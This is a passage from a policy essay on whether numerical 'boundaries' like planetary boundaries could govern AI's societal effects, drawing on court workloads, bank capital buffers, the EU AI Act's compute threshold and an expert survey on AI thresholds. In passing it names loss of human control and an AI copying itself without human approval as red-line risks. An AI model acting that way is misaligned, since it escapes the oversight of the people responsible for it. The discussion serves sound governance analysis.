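The overload threshold in the queueing example is not defined in terms of AI. If two offices can each handle 100 cases a week, one that receives 80 can take 25% more, while one that receives 99 can take only 1% more. The same increase in AI use could therefore overload the second office but not the first, because the first office's government paid for more staff or designed a simpler procedure. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* notes that British public bodies are dealing with the extra complaints without any extra budget.

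AI changes how quickly demand can grow. Self-represented cases in American federal courts rose by 32% in one year, while Congress last comprehensively increased the number of district judges in 1990. If demand grows by 10% a year and capacity by 2%, an office that starts at 80% of capacity reaches its limit in about three years. If capacity grows by 8%, it takes about twelve. As a warning, governments could usefully compare this number of years with the time they need to hire people or change the law.

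Some public services have limited capacity because many eligible people have not applied in the past. Schmitz and colleagues point out that Britain's benefits ministry bases its budgets on how many eligible people have previously claimed, and that some governments knowingly keep difficult procedures because they reduce claims. If AI helped every eligible person to claim, such a service could run out of staff and money even if every claim were legitimate.

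## Does a boundary hide value judgements?

Every boundary contains value judgements, because someone has to decide what to protect and how much risk to take with it. Presenting the boundary as a scientific finding hides those judgements. The scientists who proposed the planetary boundaries acknowledged from the start that their limits depended partly on attitudes to risk. But some of them also called the limits "non-negotiable", and critics accused them of trying to rule by expertise. Limits on AI are more open to this charge, because people disagree far more about what a healthy press or a fair labour market is than about whether they want a stable climate.

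### Five choices behind a limit

Britain's benefits ministry bases its budget on past claims, so if AI helps more eligible people to fill in the forms, the queue grows. Whether that is a harm depends on what the government wants to protect. The extra claims are a pressure to limit if it wants quick decisions, but if it wants everyone to receive the help they are entitled to, they are progress and the problem is a shortage of staff.

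The government also needs a baseline. If it uses the number of claims before ChatGPT, it accepts as normal that many eligible people go without. It then has to decide how much risk of a breakdown to accept, since a lower risk requires more staff or fewer claims.

Setting a boundary also means weighing different people's losses. Suppose a new sorting system cuts the wait by one week for 900 claimants but adds eight weeks for 100 people with unusual cases. The average wait falls by 0.1 weeks, so an indicator based on the average improves. But if each extra week counts twice as much as each week saved, the system does more harm than good, and data on waiting times can't show whether that weighting is right.

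Finally, claimants, the ministry's staff and the finance minister would probably make these decisions differently, so where the limit is set depends partly on who is chosen to set it.

Earth-system scientists face the same choices. Coral reefs and ice sheets are in danger at different temperatures, and their loss would hurt different people. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) acknowledged in 2013 that defining a single critical threshold for dangerous climate change requires value judgements.

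### How much evidence is enough?

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. The American philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument about it in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a scientific claim, so a scientist who accepts the claim must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work, not only as private citizens.

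Richard Rudner compared two claims, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would want much stronger evidence for the first, because a mistake could kill someone.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report that a claim is 90% likely to be true and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered this objection. A scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the claim that the probability is 90%, and the evidence for that claim is also incomplete.

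Jeffrey's approach still has some merit, because a range of probabilities leaves more of the decision to the public than a single verdict does. But someone who publishes a boundary can't use it as a defence, because they have already decided which risks are acceptable, and Jeffrey wanted to leave that decision to others.

In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to the earlier stages of research. One example was a study of whether dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, causes cancer in rats. Experts examined the same slides of rat livers at different times and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and an expert had to classify them one way or the other. Counting too many tumours could lead to needless regulation, while counting too few could expose people to a dangerous chemical. Douglas argued that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for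 the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes and should consider those consequences in such decisions.

AI-text detectors involve the same kind of decision. A detector gives each text a score, and someone chooses the score above which a text counts as AI-written. A low cut-off catches more AI text but also flags more human writers. Researchers who estimate AI's share of the web can correct for false alarms afterwards. A prize jury can't do that for a single author, so it should require a much higher score before it accuses anyone.

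Douglas accepts using values to decide how much evidence to require, but not using them in place of evidence. A researcher who thinks wrongful evictions are terrible may demand strong proof before declaring an AI system safe for housing courts, but may not count that view as evidence that the system makes mistakes.

### From the cost of errors to a safety margin

A little arithmetic shows how much the safety margin depends on values. Let *p* be the chance that a given level of carbon dioxide is already past a dangerous threshold. Calling the level safe when it is dangerous costs *M* (a missed danger), and calling it dangerous when it is safe costs *F* (a false alarm). The expected cost is *pM* for calling it safe and (1 − *p*)*F* for calling it dangerous. The two are equal when

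p = F/(F + M)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the highest acceptable chance that a level is dangerous is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the chance is any higher, it is better to call the level dangerous.

To turn this into a boundary, we can assume that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the zone of uncertainty. The table uses the 2009 zone of 350 to 550 ppm and the narrower 2015 zone of 350 to 450 ppm.

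| Missed danger compared with false alarm | Highest acceptable chance | Boundary with the 2009 zone | Boundary with the 2015 zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 450 ppm | 400 ppm |
| 3 times as bad | 25% | 400 ppm | 375 ppm |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 370 ppm | 360 ppm |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 352 ppm | 351 ppm |

People who use the same evidence and differ only in how they weigh the two errors can set boundaries almost 100 ppm apart. Someone who used the 2009 zone and weighed both errors equally would say the 2025 concentration of 426.8 ppm was still within the limit.

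The actual boundary of 350 ppm is at the bottom of both zones. In this simple model, that makes sense only if a missed danger is so bad that a false alarm hardly matters by comparison. That view would also explain why the boundary did not move in 2015, since new evidence about the upper end of the zone makes no difference to someone who won't accept any risk inside it.

Such extreme caution is easier to justify for ice sheets than for AI. If an AI tool finds cancers that doctors miss, keeping it out of hospitals leads to deaths, so a false alarm can be as deadly as a missed danger. Setting the boundary at the bottom of the zone is then not clearly the cautious choice.

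A legislature could settle part of this in advance, for example by accepting at most a 10% chance of a breakdown and asking experts to find the corresponding level of AI deployment. The law already does something similar when it sets different standards of proof for criminal convictions and civil claims, with a higher one for convictions, and leaves judges and juries to apply them. But a legislature can't vote on every borderline slide or court record. It would have to give general guidance, such as to count doubtful cases as harm, and check afterwards whether the experts had followed it.

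### The charge of rule by experts

The main political objection to planetary boundaries is about who decides. In *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, Biermann and Kim (2020) point out that almost everyone behind the 2009 proposal was a natural scientist, and that the group did not systematically ask governments or citizens for their views. The group acknowledged that its limits involved value judgements, but according to Biermann and Kim, this did not change how it worked.

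They give the example of river pollution. If a maximum discharge is a policy target, politicians weigh clean water against jobs and other needs, and voters can hold them responsible. If it is a natural boundary, experts identify it, and politicians can only make sure that nobody crosses it. The number can be the same in both cases, but experts have more power in the second.

How much this matters depends on the subject. Biermann and Kim see little difficulty with the ozone layer, because hardly anyone disputed the aim of fully restoring it. They worry more about limits on land and fresh water, where basic human needs are at stake and conditions vary widely between regions.

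Others have been harsher. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Planetary Boundaries as Power Grab*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. calls the framework the basis for a "power grab by the experts". He quotes Melissa Leach, a development researcher, who objects to the "closing down of uncertainty" in favour of messages that everyone is supposed to agree on. She contrasts this with places where people openly argue about their interests and the future they want.

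Some of the framework's creators had invited the accusation. In 2011 Steffen, Rockström and the economist Robert Costanza wrote that the world would eventually need an institution with authority above individual countries, a "global referee" to make sure nobody broke the limits. They did not say that scientists should run it, and countries could still decide whether to create one, but critics understandably expected the referee to be an expert.

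"Power grab" exaggerates what has happened since. When the group proposed its limit of 350 ppm, the carbon dioxide concentration was about 387 ppm, and governments have since let it rise by another 40 ppm. The charge is fairer as a criticism of language. Calling a limit non-negotiable suggests that anyone who wants a different one has misunderstood the science, when they may simply be willing to take more risk.

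### Who pays for a global limit

Biermann and Kim also report the objection that global limits can be unfair to poorer countries. The 2009 limit on land use, which allowed crops on no more than 15% of the world's ice-free land, was controversial because it could restrict farming in countries that still needed to expand it. The 2015 revision replaced it with a minimum of 75% of the original forest cover. But many European countries cut down their forests centuries ago and grew rich on the farmland, so most of the duty to preserve forest would fall on countries that have not done the same.

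A limit for the whole planet also doesn't show how much each country may use. One calculation of Switzerland's share assumed that everyone in the world has an equal right to the environment. It also counted the damage done abroad to make goods for Swiss consumers, which was about half of Switzerland's total. Both choices are defensible, but neither follows from Earth-system science. It would also be defensible to give poorer countries a larger share because they caused less of the past damage.

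A global cap on computing power for AI would raise the same issue. Suppose a rich country has ten units of computing power per person and a poor one has one. If a treaty freezes both, the rich country permanently keeps its tenfold advantage, even though it contributed most to the problem. The poor country might reasonably see the treaty as a way to keep it out of the market.

### How the defenders reply

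The researchers who developed the framework reply that they never denied the role of values. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues said that a safe distance depends on how societies deal with risk. In the 2011 article that proposed a global referee, Steffen, Rockström and Costanza described the position of a boundary as "largely based on human perceptions of risk". They insist only that thresholds exist whatever people prefer, and they chose a criterion, the conditions of the Holocene, that others can examine and dispute.

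They also argue that the limits leave societies free to choose how to develop within them. Societies do have that choice, but whoever sets a global limit has already made part of the decision about fairness, because a strict limit and a loose one harm different people. For example, poorer countries are likely to suffer more than rich ones if the world aims for 2°C of warming instead of 1.5°C.

Later work brought justice into the method. Rockström had argued for a more equal world in an essay on planetary boundaries, and the geographer Noel Castree objected that this was a separate criticism of inequality that did not follow from the research. In 2023 Rockström and a large group that included social scientists made justice one of the criteria for the limits instead of a conclusion drawn from them.

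For climate change, the group proposed 1.5°C of warming as the safe limit, mainly because of the risk of tipping points. Its just limit was 1°C, because many people already suffer serious harm above that level. Publishing both figures lets readers see that the added concern for justice lowers the limit by half a degree.

In 2020, Jonathan Pickering, a political scientist, and Åsa Persson, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, gave the fullest reply to the charge of rule by experts. They think planetary boundaries can be compatible with democracy if experts, citizens and politicians divide the work.

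One existing idea was that experts should map the options and leave society to choose a route. Pickering and Persson would also let experts put up warning signs at what they consider a safe distance from danger, as long as they explain their criteria. Society can still ignore a sign and accept the risk.

They distinguish between planetary boundaries, which come mainly from scientific work informed by public attitudes to risk, and planetary targets, which politicians negotiate. The model for this is European air pollution policy, in which scientists estimate critical loads, the amounts of pollution that nature can withstand, and governments agree on target loads, which also take cost and feasibility into account. A target can be stricter or looser than the scientists' figure, and anyone can compare the two.

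The work moves back and forth between experts, politicians and citizens. Citizens can challenge the experts' idea of an unacceptable risk, for example in organised discussions, and experts can correct citizens' mistakes about the evidence. Political debate may also show that attitudes to risk have changed, which would be a reason to revise the boundary. If a target proves impossible to reach, society may have to reconsider the aim as well as the means.

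For AI, the separation could work like this. Suppose researchers estimate that a court's procedures would start to fail somewhere between 90 and 110 new cases a week, and they warn against going above 90. Parliament sets the target at 95 because it wants people without lawyers to have better access to the court. The gap of five cases is a political decision that voters can see, and if the court's procedures start to fail, they know that parliament took the risk.

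Biermann and Kim write that it "remains to be seen" whether the planetary framework can support such a process, and their doubt is reasonable. A national parliament can negotiate with a national court, but there is no global electorate to discuss a global boundary. Even in one country, the experts' number comes first and is likely to shape the debate. A politician who proposes 95 cases would have to defend five extra cases if researchers had announced 90, but would look cautious if they had announced 100.

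### Societal boundaries

The political scientist Ulrich Brand and his co-authors went further in 2021, proposing societal boundaries, which are limits that societies set for themselves democratically. These can apply to inequality, poverty and exploitation as well as environmental damage. They are meant to secure the conditions for a good life for everyone.

Brand's group accepts that planetary boundaries have made people aware of environmental problems other than climate change. But they object to the idea of a single humanity that crosses the boundaries together, because it hides who causes the damage and who suffers from it. They mainly blame capitalism and its dependence on growth. Many economists would dispute this, but one can support democratic limits without agreeing with Brand's group about capitalism.

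The proposal draws on an old idea of freedom. "Autonomy" literally means giving oneself laws, so a limit that people agree on can be an exercise of freedom as well as a restriction. Brand's group, drawing on the philosophers André Gorz and Cornelius Castoriadis, defines social freedom as the right not to live at other people's expense. For example, having no limit on river pollution may make a factory owner freer, but not the people who live downstream.

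They point to movements that have already imposed limits, such as campaigns to leave oil in the ground. One survey they cite covered 649 cases in which people resisted energy projects, and over a quarter of the projects were cancelled, suspended or delayed. Local resistance can therefore work, but a successful protest is not necessarily a democratic decision by society as a whole. The survey also included resistance to low-carbon energy projects, so some of the victories may have made it harder to stay within the planetary boundary for climate change.

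Societal boundaries suit many questions about AI because they don't require a tipping point. A country could decide that a human judge must rule on every criminal charge, even if an AI system made fewer mistakes. Its citizens might believe that whoever can send a person to prison should be answerable for that decision. No experiment could refute that belief, and the country could openly present the limit as a value judgement rather than a scientific finding.

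But a democratic decision can't remove a real threshold. If an office can clear 100 cases a week and receives 120, its backlog grows by 20 a week even if parliament declares that load acceptable. A government therefore needs to estimate what its institutions can handle as well as decide what it wants from them.

### Would a democracy limit itself?

Brand's group concedes that a democratic society may not choose to limit itself. The sociologist Ingolfur Blühdorn sees this as a much deeper problem. He agrees that planetary boundaries look objective but depend on social norms that can change. But he doubts that more democracy would produce the limits the group hopes for.

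In *Recreational experientialism at 'the abyss'* (2022), Blühdorn starts from Western countries' view of themselves as open societies, which reject absolute truths and value individual freedom and diversity. Such a society will find it hard to accept any limit as beyond dispute. Social movements have spent decades challenging inherited restrictions, often for good reasons. In the process, Blühdorn argues, people's ideas of freedom and a good life have expanded so far that it is impossible for everyone in the world to live by them. Many people then defend their own way of life by excluding others. Environmental movements have also tried self-limitation, but these experiments were mostly small and easy to reverse, and they gave people more options while rarely taking any away.

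Blühdorn (2025) applies this to Brand in *Hinterm Horizont geht's weiter*, a review of a later book by Brand and Markus Wissen. Brand and Wissen rely on making democracy more democratic. Blühdorn replies that this project helped to increase resource use and left many people feeling that democracy no longer works. He points to the revolt in Germany against what opponents call the Greens' politics of prohibition. In *Soziologische Zeitenwende*, he asks whether collective self-limitation can still serve as a guiding idea.

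He also thinks that the norms by which people recognise a crisis are weakening. People get used to what once seemed a catastrophe, such as a warmer climate or migrants drowning at sea. If something similar happened with AI, voters used to fake news reports might choose a limit close to the level they already lived with.

Blühdorn identifies a real weakness but overstates it. Democracies have limited themselves before. Many banned smoking in restaurants and bars, although smoking was common and profitable, and they agreed to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These limits were less of a burden on most people than a large cut in consumption would be. A limit on AI in criminal courts might be closer to the smoking bans, while a limit on everyday AI use could meet the resistance that Blühdorn describes.

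The objection applies equally to boundaries proposed by experts. In a democracy, a scientific boundary also needs a majority before it becomes law. If voters refuse to limit themselves, they can ignore a warning from scientists as easily as a proposal from a social movement.

### Society has no Holocene

The reason for choosing the Holocene as a baseline is easy to accept, although the choice has its critics. Farming and cities developed in its climate, and people with opposite political views all need reliable harvests and stable coastlines. No past state of the press, the labour market or the courts has that kind of support as a baseline.

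Someone worried about disinformation might choose the mid-twentieth century as a baseline, because a few newspapers and broadcasters reached most American households. But a small group of editors, nearly all of them white men, decided what counted as news. The early web gave many more people a voice but fewer reasons to agree on the facts. Choosing between these baselines means choosing between common knowledge and open access, which people will rank differently even if they value both.

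The labour market has the same difficulty. In the decades after the Second World War, a factory worker in a rich country could often expect a steady job and rising pay. But until 1964, no federal law in the United States stopped private employers from refusing to hire someone for being a woman. A baseline taken from those years would have to separate the rising pay from the discrimination, and historians disagree about how much one depended on the other.

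A recent baseline seems easier to set for the courts. Before ChatGPT, about 11% of civil cases in American federal courts involved someone without a lawyer, and the share has since risen to almost 17%. The courts are under unusual pressure compared with that earlier level. But the earlier level was too low relative to the number of people who deserved a hearing, because many people with good claims couldn't afford a lawyer and so never sued.

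A limit for courts could start from a legal promise instead of from history. The European Convention on Human Rights, which governments with very different politics have signed, guarantees a fair hearing within a reasonable time. That promise doesn't depend on whether any past court kept it. People would still have to put a number on "reasonable", but they would be arguing about months of waiting rather than which decade was best. An equally specific promise about the press is harder to find, because governments that guarantee press freedom have rarely agreed on what the press should achieve.

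Limiting the speed of change also avoids the need for an ideal past, but it isn't neutral either, because giving existing arrangements time to adapt benefits the people they serve well. If a government slows the spread of AI tutors so that schools can adjust, pupils with good teachers lose little, but those whose school can't find a mathematics teacher may lose a year of learning.

### Whose stability?

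Many proposals for limits on AI aim to keep society stable, but an unjust society can also be stable. Racial segregation in the American South lasted for generations, and the civil rights movement challenged it with marches, boycotts and lawsuits. An index that counted protests, court cases and distrust of officials as signs of danger would have risen sharply in the early 1960s. A government that used this index to set limits might have restricted the movement's means of communication to bring it down.

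AI could lead to similar mistakes on a smaller scale. Suppose tenants use chatbots to contest evictions, and the number of contested cases doubles. Landlords wait longer for their property and judges have more work, so the housing system looks less stable. But if half the tenants turn out to be in the right, there were fewer disputes before partly because tenants didn't know how to defend themselves. The number of wrongful evictions would be a better response variable than the number of disputes, although it is harder to measure.

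The intended audience also affects which harms count. Suppose the largest employer in a town introduces AI. Its owners gain $30 million a year, and 500 workers together lose $20 million in pay.

| | Gain or loss a year |
|---|---|
| Owners | +$30 million |
| Workers | −$20 million, or $40,000 each |
| Total | +$10 million |

A limit based on the total is not crossed. An investor might still worry that angry workers could strike or vote for strict regulation, but then the workers' loss matters only as a threat to profits. If the town is too weak to protest, the investor's risk disappears while the workers are no better off. A limit designed for workers would count the $40,000 directly, but it might overlook customers, who may now pay less for the company's products.

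Thomä and Caldecott wrote the first report on Silicon Boundaries largely for investors, though their framework includes lost jobs and human dignity. When they set numbers, they will have to decide whether a harm counts whenever it hurts people or only when it destabilises society. Workers and claimants would be more likely to notice the difference than a panel of financial experts.

### Does a published number expose its values?

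Defenders of numerical limits reasonably reply that every policy contains value judgements, including the decision to have no limit. If a government sets none, companies and their customers decide how much AI a society gets, and everyone else has little say. A published number at least gives opponents something definite to argue against.

There is some evidence that a stated boundary makes value judgements easier to see and dispute. The 2009 group put the ocean acidification boundary at 80% of the pre-industrial value and called the choice subjective. Anyone who wants more protection for corals can propose 90% and explain why. Kandasamy's paper prints the equations behind its limit on automation, so readers can change the weights and see that the result depends heavily on them. They could not do this with a general promise to automate responsibly.

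However, readers can see the value judgements behind a number only if the reasoning is published with it, and people often repeat the number alone. For example, one climate campaign took its name from a target of 350 ppm, but the name does not show how wide the zone of uncertainty is. Politicians used the 90% threshold for government debt for about three years before Herndon, Ash and Pollin published their corrections, and they needed the original spreadsheet to make them.

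A number also draws attention to its size and away from what it measures. If a government proposed that AI should write no more than 20% of the web, critics would probably argue for 10% or 30%. They would be less likely to ask whether the AI-written share matters at all, or whether it would be better to count errors on medical sites.

Scientists can be more open than this. In the 1990s the German Advisory Council on Global Change proposed "guard rails" for the climate, including a maximum of 2°C of warming, and said openly that they were a value judgement about which risks are intolerable. This openness evidently did not stop governments from later adopting 2°C in the Paris Agreement, together with the aim of trying to stay below 1.5°C.

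An AI regulator could do the same by publishing several limits and the assumption behind each side by side, as in the table for carbon dioxide. It might report that hospitals can introduce 50 new AI systems a year if a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless delay, and 80 if the two are equally bad. Doctors, patients and companies could then argue about the ratio, which is what they disagree about.

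Even publishing all the weights would not reveal a harm that nobody had thought to include. The planetary framework described its nine limits in detail, but it did not cover hunger until Raworth added a social minimum. People affected by a limit are often the first to notice such a gap. For example, a claimant may know that the ministry's new chatbot answers within seconds but can't understand her accent. Records of waiting times would not show that problem.

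## What could governments do with a boundary, and what are the alternatives?

A government can use a number as a warning that prompts a review, as a trigger that starts a response agreed in advance, or as a ceiling that nobody may exceed. The evidence on AI's effects on society is good enough for some warnings, and for triggers in institutions that measure their workload well, but not for a ceiling on AI across a whole society. The best working example is in banking, where regulators can make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. This strengthens the banks without capping their loans. Bans and rules for specific harms don't need a boundary, though they can miss harm that builds up from many lawful uses.

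### Warnings, triggers and ceilings

A court that can handle 100 new cases a week might set a limit of 95. If the limit is a warning, officials look into the reasons when filings reach it. If it is a trigger, money for temporary judges becomes available without another vote. If it is a ceiling, the court turns the next case away.

The planetary boundaries are warnings, since no law requires anyone to act when the world crosses one. Claudia Sahm designed her recession rule as a trigger. The permanent cap that Acemoglu's model places on the accuracy of AI advice would be a ceiling.

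A more drastic response needs stronger evidence because a false alarm does more harm. A response is worthwhile once the chance of overload exceeds F/(F + M), the same formula as for a safety margin, where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed overload. Suppose a missed overload at the court does 90 units of harm. A needless review does 10, so a review is worthwhile once the chance of overload exceeds 10%. Turning people away needlessly does 90, so the chance would have to exceed 50%. At a chance of 30%, the court should review its workload but keep accepting cases.

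### How bank regulators use a number

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, such as past profits and money from selling shares. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra capital requirement that can rise during lending booms.

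The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how to calculate a suggested buffer. Regulators divide all credit to households and businesses by the country's yearly economic output. The credit gap is this ratio minus its long-run trend, which they estimate with a statistical filter that gives recent years more weight.

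If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide suggests no extra capital. At 10 points or more, it suggests 2.5% of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Between the two marks, the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the formula as

extra capital (%) = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

The table applies this to British data from before and during the crisis. The buffer did not exist then, so the last column shows what the guide would have suggested.

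| Quarter | Credit as a share of output | Long-run trend | Gap (points) | Suggested extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2004 | 121.4% | 121.1% | 0.3 | 0% |
| Q3 2004 | 125.4% | 122.6% | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| Q1 2006 | 134.3% | 128.1% | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| Q3 2006 | 140.7% | 130.7% | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Q3 2007 (crisis begins) | 150.3% | 136.3% | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| Q1 2009 | 171.3% | 147.5% | 23.8 | 2.5% |

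The first signal would have come three years before the crisis, enough time for banks to raise capital. But the gap was largest in early 2009, partly because output was falling. A regulator who followed the guide alone would have kept the full requirement in place when banks needed to use the capital. The Basel Committee therefore wants regulators to announce increases up to a year ahead but lower the buffer at once when trouble starts.

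The committee chose the marks of 2 and 10 from past crises. The lower mark had to give banks two or three years' warning without requiring extra capital in normal times, and the upper one had to bring the buffer to its maximum before a major crisis. In the year before their crises, the gap averaged 13.2 points in Finland (1991) and 11.5 in the United States (2007), but −11.2 in Germany (2007) and −6.3 in Japan (2008). The committee attributes the German and Japanese crises to the banks' exposure abroad, which a measure of domestic credit could not show. A national limit on AI-written propaganda would have the same weakness if most of the propaganda came from other countries.

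Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, tested several versions of the credit gap on data from 41 economies between 1970 and 2017. About 30% of the signals were wrong whichever version they used, so a regulator who followed them mechanically could expect to be wrong about three years in ten. The best alternative to the official method would give a correct signal in only about one more quarter per decade.

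A boom also raises the trend itself. In Britain the trend rose from 110% in early 1999 to almost 148% ten years later, so credit that would once have looked excessive came to count as normal. This would be a bigger problem for AI, which has only a few years of data. If a trend were fitted to court filings since 2022, much of the recent surge would count as normal.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), describes the guide as a starting point, so regulators don't have to follow it. The Committee expects them to consider other evidence and explain their decisions. This approach falls between a warning and a trigger, and the European Central Bank (2019) calls it "guided discretion".

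The buffer's main purpose is to let banks keep lending after a boom ends. The committee regards any slowing of the boom itself as a side benefit. A similar rule for courts would give them more staff when filings rise well above their usual level, and would leave people free to use chatbots. It would still need thresholds like the buffer's 2 and 10, and there are no past AI crises to base them on.

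### Thresholds for AI models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Such a model counts as posing a systemic risk, and its developer has to take extra precautions. These must cover the risks of cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

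The law allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. A developer can contest it by showing that a model lacks the relevant capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model that used less computing power than the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria that include the model's size and the quality of its training data (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). It has to change the threshold when better methods or hardware make it outdated.

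Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. These thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than how much computing power went into it. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a framework might require the developer to protect the model against theft and block certain requests. If the developer can't provide adequate safeguards, it is supposed to pause. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than computing power is, but they are harder to measure, and tests may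 miss some of them.

### What experts want from thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts which kinds of threshold they favoured. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 responses. The table sorts some of the statements by how a threshold would be used.

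| Use | Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A developer should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Warning | Training compute should help identify systems that need closer examination | 0.68 |
| Trigger | A developer should add safeguards if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 1.23 |
| Ceiling | A developer should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
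| Ceiling | Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no release | 0.00 |

A red line here is a capability that no safeguard could make acceptable, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human approval. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. The experts supported a firm stop at red lines but were neutral about one at risk thresholds, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. Estimates of when AI would damage a whole society are even less reliable, so by the same reasoning societal boundaries are better used as warnings than as firm stops.

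The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest in setting thresholds were a concern (1.54), and they clearly rejected leaving the task to AI companies alone (−1.43). The experts' own interests may have affected some answers. Participants from the private sector slightly opposed using training compute to select models for closer examination (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79).

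The survey shows which thresholds experts prefer, but not whether thresholds work. Its questions did not cover whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are.

### One model or many

Compute and capability thresholds apply to one model at a time, while a societal boundary concerns the combined effect of many models. If five chatbots each help people file 25 cases a week, a court that can handle 100 cases a week receives 125. None of the chatbots would overload the court alone, and all five might be far below a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

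Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, make a similar criticism of the AI Act. They point out that research on systemic risk in finance looks mainly at how institutions affect one another. An AI system can also cause widespread harm through its connections, for example if many employers rely on the same biased model, or if different models trained on similar data fail in the same situation. A compute threshold could miss a small model that essential services rely on heavily and catch a very large one that few people use.

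They prefer some features of another European law, the Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The number of users reflects AI deployment more directly than training compute does, because developers train a model once, but its effect on society depends on how people use it afterwards. Some respondents to Schuett's public consultation also suggested thresholds based on the number of users or economic impact.

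Even a threshold for users covers only one service at a time. To enforce a societal boundary, a government would have to add up the effects of all services and then decide which should change.

### Dividing a shared limit

Giving each of the five chatbots a fifth of the court's capacity would penalise the most popular one. Dividing the limit according to past use would protect established companies from new competitors. Auctioning the shares would raise money for the court, but companies might then reserve legal help for customers who could pay. The companies would also struggle to comply, because they usually don't know which of their users go on to file a case.

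Countries would have a similar argument, but banking offers a partial solution. A bank's buffer depends on where it lends. If 60% of its relevant lending is in a country with a 2% buffer and 40% is in a country with a 0.5% buffer, its overall buffer is 1.4%. Its home regulator can require more, but within the agreed range it must not set a lower buffer than the country where the bank lends. Foreign banks therefore can't avoid the requirement, and no one has to divide a worldwide limit on credit.

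AI providers could follow the limits of each country where people use their services. This would work for courts and schools, whose users are mostly in one country. It would do less to prevent harm that crosses borders, such as propaganda or an attack on another country's power grid.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The experts in Schuett's survey largely agreed that this is a problem for AI thresholds (1.20). A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and improve the model in ways that use less computing power. The model would stay below the EU's threshold, but the threshold would become a less reliable indicator of what models can do.

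A broad measure is harder to evade than a narrow one. The Basel Committee counts credit from all lenders, partly so that banks can't lower the gap by moving loans elsewhere in the financial system. Drehmann (2013), in *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, found that total credit also predicts crises better than bank credit alone. The EU has closed one loophole by counting smaller variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose.

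A court has another reason to measure workload in hours. People could get around a limit on the number of filings by combining several claims in one enormous document. The court should also keep checking something the limit does not cover, such as how often it makes errors.

The incentive to manipulate a number grows as more depends on it. A company gains little from avoiding a warning that leads only to a review, but a great deal from staying under a ceiling that would otherwise keep its product off the market. Ceilings therefore need the strongest evidence, but they also give companies the most reason to distort it.

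### Which lever acts on the harm?

Measuring a harm reliably doesn't give a government a way to reduce it. Employers have been hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, but restricting AI might not reverse this, since interest rates and changes in education may also be responsible. Paying employers to take on apprentices would target hiring directly, whatever caused the decline. The three levers below differ in how directly they act on the harm.

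**Compute caps** can limit either the training of a single model or the total computing power available for AI. A cap on training could slow the development of the most capable models, but it would not limit the use of existing ones. A cap on total compute would affect use more directly and would be practical to check. But scarce computing power would go to whoever paid most, perhaps an advertising company rather than a free clinic. Better software would also weaken the cap. If the computing power needed for a task halved each year, the same data centres could do eight times as much after three years. Compute caps are the weakest of the three options for preventing specific social harms.

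**Limits on the speed of adoption** give institutions time to prepare. Even slowing the growth of demand can help a lot. If a court starts at 80% of its capacity and that capacity grows by 2% a year, it would reach its limit in three years with filings growing by 10% a year, but in almost eight with filings growing by 5%. However, the limits also make some people wait longer for help that AI could already give them.

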